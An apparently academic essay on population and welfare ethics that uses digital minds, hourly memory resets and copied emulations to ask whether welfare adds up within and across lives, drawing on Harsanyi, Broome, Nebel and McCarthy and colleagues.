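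A weighted sum can't capture the view, which Cullity holds about Mandela, that overcoming hardship adds something of its own. Suppose we change prospects C and D so that the hours are good or bad instead of good or neutral. In C both hours are good or both are bad. In D one is good and the other bad, with an even chance of either order. Each hour still has an even chance of being good, so C and D are equally good on any weighted sum. But only D can give the mind a bad hour followed by a good one, and a judge who values recovery may prefer D for that reason, even if she isn't cautious.

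In his 2022 lecture, Broome lists other possibilities, including that the end of a life matters most, that the beginning does, that a high peak is good, and that it is better for a life to stay steady. He says choosing among them seems to be mostly a matter of intuition. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that principles opposed to adding sometimes apply within a single life, so we should reject a widely accepted conception of self-interest. Someone who would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, however long the oyster lived, must also deny that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its moments, or give the oyster's later hours so little weight that its total stays below Haydn's.

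### A mind that forgets every hour

Suppose an engineer restores a digital mind to its starting state at the end of every hour for thirty years, and plays it a different piece of music each hour so that no hour repeats another. A second mind hears the same pieces in the same order and remembers them. Suppose too that each hour is as pleasant for one mind as for the other. This is a strong assumption, because the second mind may grow tired of music or learn to hear more in it, but we need it to isolate the effect of memory.

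For the mind that forgets, no hour can influence a later one. It can't get bored, and it can't finish anything that takes longer than an hour unless it leaves notes outside the program. If we asked it in the thirtieth year to compare an hour with thirty years, it would know no more about living for decades than it did on the first day.

Separability implies that the two runs are equally good, since they match hour by hour. Many people will think the second mind's run is better, because the first mind's thirty years consist only of first hours. *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* reports a similar reaction to a stranger case, in which a single mind spends each minute simulating a different person and never returns to anyone. Its author feels sure that this mind matters less than a normal person, even though adding up happy moments gives no reason to think so. A commenter replies that people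 have almost no intuitions about lives that aren't continuous. That seems fair, and someone who finds the first mind's forgetting sad may be imagining a person with amnesia, who has lost things that the first mind never had.

Broome's main objection to separability may explain the reaction better. He compares two populations in which two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people in one population live twice as long as people in the other. If times were separable, the populations would be equally good, because they are equally good at each moment. Yet the population with longer lives seems better. Broome calls the view that they are equally good "separatism", and finds it implausible but defensible.

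Broome shows that we can't keep separability by treating the length of someone's life as part of how well off she is at each time. Suppose two populations each have two people alive at any time. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one of the two people has a three-year life and the other has a one-year life. The two lengths add up to four years at every time in both populations, so the method rates them equally. But twelve years of living make up six lives in the first population and eight in the second, so lives are shorter on average in the second. The method doesn't reflect this because it counts longer-lived people more often.

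The objection concerns how time is divided *between* lives, so someone can accept it and still add up welfare within one life. Whether it applies to the mind that forgets depends on what a reset does. If the same individual continues through every reset, both minds live for thirty years, and only memory and the connections it makes possible could make one run better. A judge could measure that difference by comparing thirty years with resets to a gamble between thirty years without resets and thirty neutral years. This comparison doesn't assume separability, though the judge's caution about risk may affect the answer.

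If each reset instead ends one life and begins another, no life in the first run lasts longer than the good hour, so R is 1 for each life. The run contains 262,980 such lives, and we need a way to add welfare across lives to say how much better the run is than a single good hour.

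## What does adding welfare across many runs require?

An operator has room for either ten hour-long runs or one thirty-year run, and each run would be the whole life of a different mind. Even if we knew how good each run would be for its mind, we would still need a rule for combining these values, and adding them up seems natural. We would also need a rule for a computer that resets a mind every hour for thirty years, if each reset ends one life and begins another.

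### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto had criticised the idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities that we can measure and compare by intuition. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, from 1955, instead derives a sum from assumptions about how prospects are ranked. Suppose two minds, Ada and Ben, will each have one run whatever the operator does. Harsanyi assumes that the rankings of prospects by what is better for Ada, by what is better for Ben, and by what is better overall each satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumes the *Pareto principle*. If two prospects are equally good for each mind, they are equally good overall, and if one is at least as good for both minds and better for one, it is better overall.

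It follows that one prospect is better overall exactly when it has a higher expected value of

w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B,

where u_A and u_B are the two minds' utilities and w_A and w_B are positive weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because each mind's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Suppose Ada's run lasts an hour, Ben's lasts thirty years, and the gap from neutral to good is 1 on each mind's own scale. Weights of 1 and 10 then give the same overall ranking as equal weights would if we multiplied Ben's scale by ten. Until the scales share a unit, it means nothing to say that Ada and Ben count equally.

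McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, therefore distinguish two theorems of Harsanyi's. One yields a weighted sum and needs no comparisons between people. The other yields an unweighted sum, and assumes both comparisons and impartiality. A common unit alone isn't enough, since an operator could still count minds on cheap hardware at half weight. Impartiality rules this out by requiring that swapping the two minds' runs makes no difference overall. If one utility function u covers short and long runs for both minds, then giving Ada a good hour and Ben a neutral thirty years must be as good as the reverse:

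w_A × u(s1) + w_B × u(l0) = w_A × u(l0) + w_B × u(s1).

Rearranging gives

(w_A − w_B) × [u(s1) − u(l0)] = 0,

so the weights are equal unless the good hour and the neutral thirty years happen to be equally good. We could not write the equation down without a scale that covers both lengths of run.

Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about whether the utilities in this sum measure welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) address this dispute by starting instead with a sum that ranks outcomes without risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while respecting Harsanyi's conditions. Any observer who meets those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the original sum, so equal weights still need a separate argument.

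### When the number of runs changes

A misplaced zero does not affect the comparison when the same minds exist in every option, but our operator's options contain different numbers of minds. Suppose each short run scores 3 and the long run scores 25, and we then discover that zero was misplaced and every score is 1 too high.

| | Ten short runs | One long run |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 × 3 = 30 | 25 |
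| Every score lowered by 1 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 24 |

The correction subtracts 10 from the first total but only 1 from the second, so the order reverses. The two options tie when every score is too high by 5/9. To compare totals, we therefore need to know where the neutral level is, and we can't work that out from the unit ratio R.

*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) lists several proposals for where to set zero. It could be the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse, the value of never existing, or the value that lives approach as they get arbitrarily short. The last proposal seems easy to apply to a program, since stopping it after one step would probably leave no time for anything good or bad. But the proposals can disagree. Nebel cites Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view that a life can be better for someone than never existing without being good enough to make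 the world better. If never running is at 0 and only runs above 1 improve the world, the second row of the table gives the totals that matter for the operator's choice.

Comparing the runs' averages doesn't require a zero. The long run's average score is 22 higher than the short runs' average in both rows of the table. But Nebel reports a result of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that counts against using only comparisons of this kind. Given modest assumptions, a ranking that never relies on a zero must count an additional life as an improvement exactly when its welfare is above the existing average. If every mind were suffering terribly, it would then be good to create another that suffered slightly less. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to know more than how runs compare with each other, even if they don't believe in adding welfare.

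### What it takes for welfare to have a sum

A common interval scale for short and long runs lets us add *differences* in welfare, such as Ada's gain and Ben's loss. Nebel points out that it doesn't let us add the runs' levels of welfare, and that merely calling some level zero doesn't help, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't make it the absence of temperature. Derek Parfit compared the welfare in a large population of mediocre lives to the milk in a vast heap of bottles, each containing one drop. Amounts of milk can be added together, but many other things we measure can't. Two baths at 2 degrees Celsius don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. Similarly, diamond's number on the Mohs scale (10) is the sum of topaz's (8) and gypsum's (2), but diamond's hardness isn't the sum of theirs.

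He takes the measurement of length as his model. We can lay two rods end to end to make a third. Suppose that "at least as long as" is transitive and complete, that it doesn't matter which rods we join first, that attaching the same rod to two others never changes which is longer, and that no rod is infinitely longer than another. Then we can assign numbers to rods so that a longer rod always gets a higher number, and the number for two joined rods is the sum of their numbers. Only the unit is arbitrary. We don't have to choose a zero point, because zero is the number for anything that adds no length when we attach it.

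We therefore need an operation on lives or runs that works like joining rods. One candidate is to join stretches of a single life. The sum of Ada's welfare and Ben's would be the welfare of one longer life, made of a stretch as good as her run followed by a stretch as good as his. This requires welfare to add up within a life, so it rules out any extra value for improvement or for finishing a project. It also implies that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. That implication is hard to reject for someone who still holds that attaching the same stretch to two lives never changes how they rank. If Haydn's life consisted of equally good minutes, and one of them were no better than a million oyster hours, then his whole life would be no better than an oyster life with a million hours for each of his minutes. So if no oyster life matches Haydn's life, none matches even one minute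 of it, which is hard to believe.

We might instead place whole lives side by side in a population, but then we need a property of the population that grows as we add good lives. One candidate is how good the population is. In that case the sum exists only if the correct way to rank populations is by total welfare, and many people who talk about total welfare also care about equality. A second candidate is how much welfare the population contains, but this assumes the sum we wanted to explain. A third is how good the lives are for those who live them, but adding lives needn't increase that. Suppose that every thirty-year run in one group is better than every hour-long run in another. It seems natural to say that the lives in the first group are better for those who live them, however many hour-long runs the second group contains.

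Nebel also considers joining the basic facts that make a life good or bad for someone. A happy childhood and a sad adulthood may together be worse than their separate values suggest, because the life goes downhill. We could list the decline as a third fact with its own value, and then match each of the three with an equally good or bad fact, choosing facts that don't interact so that we can add their values. This allows the order of events to matter. But it assumes we can always find such facts, for any number of people, and combine them in one person's life. That assumption may well be false if most of what matters in a life depends on how its parts relate to each other.

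Nebel concludes that he doesn't know whether welfare has a sum. A supporter of adding can reply that if the sums of certain numbers rank every set of runs correctly, the operator can use those numbers whether or not they measure an amount of anything. Nebel accepts this for practical purposes, as long as we already know which numbers to use.

### One ranking of prospects

McCarthy and colleagues assume less about individual welfare than Harsanyi did. They start from one ranking of prospects by how good each is for whoever faces it, and derive the overall ranking from that. Suppose again that two minds will exist, Ada with a good hour and Ben with a neutral thirty years.

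The derivation uses three assumptions. The first is that it doesn't matter who gets which run, even when the swap depends on chance. Ada's and Ben's runs are therefore as good overall as a coin toss that decides which of them gets the good hour and which gets the neutral thirty years. The second is that only each mind's own chances matter. In the coin toss, each has an even chance of either run, so it would be equally good if heads gave both minds the good hour and tails gave both the neutral thirty years. The third is that when all minds are certain to fare alike, a lottery is better overall exactly when it is better for each of them. So the original outcome has the same rank overall as an even chance of a good hour or a neutral thirty years has for one mind, which is prospect A with p = 1/2.

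With more minds, the theorem gives each mind's prospect an equal chance. Suppose ten minds have neutral hours and one has a neutral thirty years. Improving all ten hours corresponds to prospect A with p = 10/11, and improving the thirty years corresponds to prospect B with the same p. The value of p at which A and B are equally good determines how many short runs we would have to improve to do as much good as improving one long run. Rhoda, the cautious judge who violates independence, finds A and B equally good when p is about 0.76. If no other runs exist, she must consider improving nineteen hour-long runs about as good as improving six thirty-year runs, even though she thinks each thirty-year improvement is ten times as large as an hour-long one.

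The overall ranking exists even if completeness, continuity and independence all fail. The judge who thinks that neither A nor B is better when p is between 0.6 and 0.9 ranks improving ten one-hour runs above improving one thirty-year run, because 10/11 is above her range. With only five one-hour runs, she can't rank the two options, because 5/6 is within that range. A judge who gives priority to any chance of a good thirty-year run, however small, violates continuity and will improve one long run rather than any number of short ones.

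We still need an individual ranking that covers both kinds of run. If we have only one ranking of prospects for hours and another for decades, neither includes a prospect with a 10-in-11 chance of a good hour and a 1-in-11 chance of a neutral thirty years. McCarthy and colleagues' result would allow us to treat such prospects as incomparable, but the operator's options would then be incomparable too. The result also keeps transitivity and impartiality.

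Dropping independence can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose Ada will certainly have a good thirty years, and the operator can give Ben either a good hour or a 30% chance of a good thirty years, with a neutral run otherwise. Rhoda thinks the hour is better for Ben, and the choice doesn't affect Ada. But when we compare the options overall by giving each mind's prospect an equal chance, Rhoda prefers the gamble, just as she did when a coin toss might give the mind a good thirty years anyway. The gamble is then better overall although it is worse for Ben and no better for Ada, which violates the principle. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, ruling out such violations is essentially equivalent to requiring independence.

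Some people will welcome the effect on equality. In an example by McCarthy and colleagues that uses Rhoda's attitude to risk, four lives at 1 are better than lives at 5, 0, 1 and 1. If the last two lives are at 0 in both options, the order reverses, and lives at 5, 0, 0 and 0 are better than lives at 1, 1, 0 and 0. An egalitarian might say that perfect equality outweighs a higher total in the first case, but that the two options in the second case differ little in inequality. Extreme enough caution leads to John Rawls's rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. A commenter on *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a forum post that summarises the paper, seems right to conclude that the result generalises Rawls as much as Harsanyi and doesn't defend one against the other. McCarthy and colleagues recommend reserving the word "utilitarian" for rankings that satisfy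 independence.

Other egalitarians will object to the assumptions themselves. If only each mind's own chances matter, it makes no difference whether Ada and Ben do well together or one does well when the other does badly. The assumptions also imply that if the operator can improve only one of two equally good runs, tossing a coin is no better than picking Ada.

To handle different numbers of runs, McCarthy and colleagues add never existing to the list of things that can happen to a mind. They also assume that mixing the same chance of never existing into two prospects doesn't change their order. Ten short runs at 3 then correspond to a certain short run, and one long run at 25 corresponds to a 1-in-10 chance of the long run and a 9-in-10 chance of never running. If never running scores 0 and the ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the values are 3 and 2.5. If it scores 1, they are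 3 and 3.4, and the order reverses as it did in the table. (Many philosophers deny that never existing can be better or worse for anyone. McCarthy and colleagues leave this open, and require only that the ranking match what is better overall when at most one person exists.)

### Many brief runs against one long life

*The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* starts by comparing Alice living happily for 80 years with Alice and Bob each living equally happily for 79. The two lives of 79 years seem better. Three lives of 78 years seem better still, and repeating such trades leads to a huge population whose members each live for a minute, or for a single computation step. The author finds it silly to prefer this population to one full life, but can't say which trade to refuse.

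A supporter of adding wouldn't make all of these trades if each gained only one person. The total rises to 1,640 years, when forty people live for 41 years each, and then falls. Eighty people who live for one year each have 80 years in total, the same as Alice alone. If every minute is equally good, it would take more than 42 million one-minute lives to outweigh Alice's life.

Someone who adds welfare across lives need not add it within them, so she can also deny that a minute is worth as much on its own as it is within a long life. Suppose neutral runs have zero welfare, and let R be the welfare of one good thirty-year run divided by that of one good one-hour run. Then more than R of the one-hour runs are better in total than the thirty-year run. Thirty years contain 262,980 hours, but R may be far higher if memory and finished projects make a long life better. If an experience takes many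 steps, a single-step run has no welfare, and the total for any number of such runs is zero.

If we add welfare across runs, enough short runs with any positive welfare will outweigh any long one. Critics can avoid this by giving up completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, excellent lives score 100, lives barely worth living score 1, and every life between −10 and 10 is incomparable with never existing. One excellent life is then better than up to ten barely good ones, and beyond ten neither option is better. We could treat very short runs in the same way. A commenter on *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* defends such gaps by comparing the chain of trades to asking how many grains make a heap. Another replies that some trade must then count as an improvement while a nearly identical one doesn't. Supporters of adding avoid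 that awkward result but must accept the population of one-minute lives.

### Identical runs

*Replication Ethics* asks whether it is better to emulate Alice's life many times or to emulate the lives of the same number of different people. The computers are isolated, so nobody outside gains anything, and each emulation of Alice is exactly the same. The author sees no reason to care whether the emulations happen side by side or one after another, provided they are certain to finish.

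On the additive view, a million identical lives are worth a million times as much as one, and just as much as a million different lives of the same quality. Since copying a program would probably be much cheaper than scanning another brain, an operator who wanted to create as much welfare as possible would have a reason to run the same person, Alice, over and over. Many people find this absurd. *Replication Ethics* finds it impossible to escape the intuition that it would be better to create a billion different people than a billion Alices, even though none of the Alices could ever get tired of her life.

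One defence of the additive view appeals to the point of view of the minds themselves. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* imagines a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and rescuing ten different ones. The eleven would argue that we should rescue them because there is one more of them, and having duplicates doesn't make their lives seem less valuable to them. Another reader finds it plausible that identical people would value themselves less.

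The disagreement concerns an assumption that McCarthy and colleagues make, that two gambles are equally good if each individual has the same chances in both. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two identical runs of Alice's life happen. In the first gamble, both happen on heads and neither on tails. In the second, one happens on heads and the other on tails. Each run has an even chance in both gambles, so if the runs are separate individuals, the assumption implies that the gambles are equally good. Someone who thinks that a second copy adds nothing will prefer the second gamble, because it guarantees that Alice's life happens once. They must therefore reject the assumption or count both runs as one individual.

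*(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* presents a difficulty for the view that identical copies count only once. If 99 identical copies count as one, then 99 out of 100 parallel worlds in which the same thing happens should also count as one, and we could no longer weigh outcomes by their probabilities. The author reluctantly goes back to counting every copy. But the argument works only if a probability is a number of copies. In an ordinary gamble only one outcome happens, so we can weigh each possible outcome by its probability and still deny that a second copy would add anything.

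Runs that are almost identical pose a harder problem for this view. Suppose one of Alice's copies briefly sees a slightly different shade of red. *Replication Ethics* argues that this tiny difference can't change the value of her life much, so if exact copies add nothing, near-copies add almost nothing. We would then need a measure of how different two lives must be before both count in full. The author warns that people could misuse such a measure to dehumanise groups whose members seem alike.

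The additive view requires a count of the runs, though not a measure of difference. We can describe a computer as one circuit or, by imagining every wire split lengthwise, as several circuits doing the same thing side by side. If both descriptions are equally good, the number of runs, and therefore the total welfare, depends on how we describe the machine.

### Living every life in turn

The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested comparing two groups of people by asking which group we would prefer if we had to live all its members' lives one after another. Nebel considers this as a way of joining lives end to end, like rods. The welfare of a population would be the value, for one person, of living every life in it without remembering the earlier ones. This approach doesn't require welfare to add up within a life, and it makes clear whom the total is good for.

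A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* calls a similar idea the "Live Every Life Once" principle. The principle matches the additive view only if the value of living one life and then another is always the sum of their separate values. If we would prefer variety in our own sequence of lives, the principle implies that variety between people is better. Similarly, someone who values keeping to one religion throughout her life has a reason to want different people to share a religion.

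The post suggests that the value of repetition depends on what we repeat. Eating the same ice cream twice, having forgotten the first time, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. Watching a great film twice in this way seems less clearly twice as good. A musician who wrote a song, lost her memory and wrote the same song again would have suffered something horrible. If that's right, welfare could add up across a thousand identical runs spent enjoying a flavour but might not across a thousand spent composing the same song.

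Nebel raises several objections to valuing lives in sequence. Someone can think her life is good and still not want to live it again and again. The order of lives may also matter, since it seems especially sad to spend one life promoting justice and the next destroying everything one had achieved. Perhaps nobody could live two lives at all. If a person survives only as long as her memories and character connect her to her past, no one person lives through the whole sequence. An engineer can restart a program with its memory erased, but the same mind may not survive the restart.

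A supporter of adding can also question whether our wishes about such a sequence tell us anything about separate people. The commenter who imagines the rescue makes this point about the eleven identical people. One person who had to live the same life eleven times might reasonably dread the repetition and the forgetting, but each of the eleven lives only once, forgets nothing, and probably isn't bothered that the others exist.
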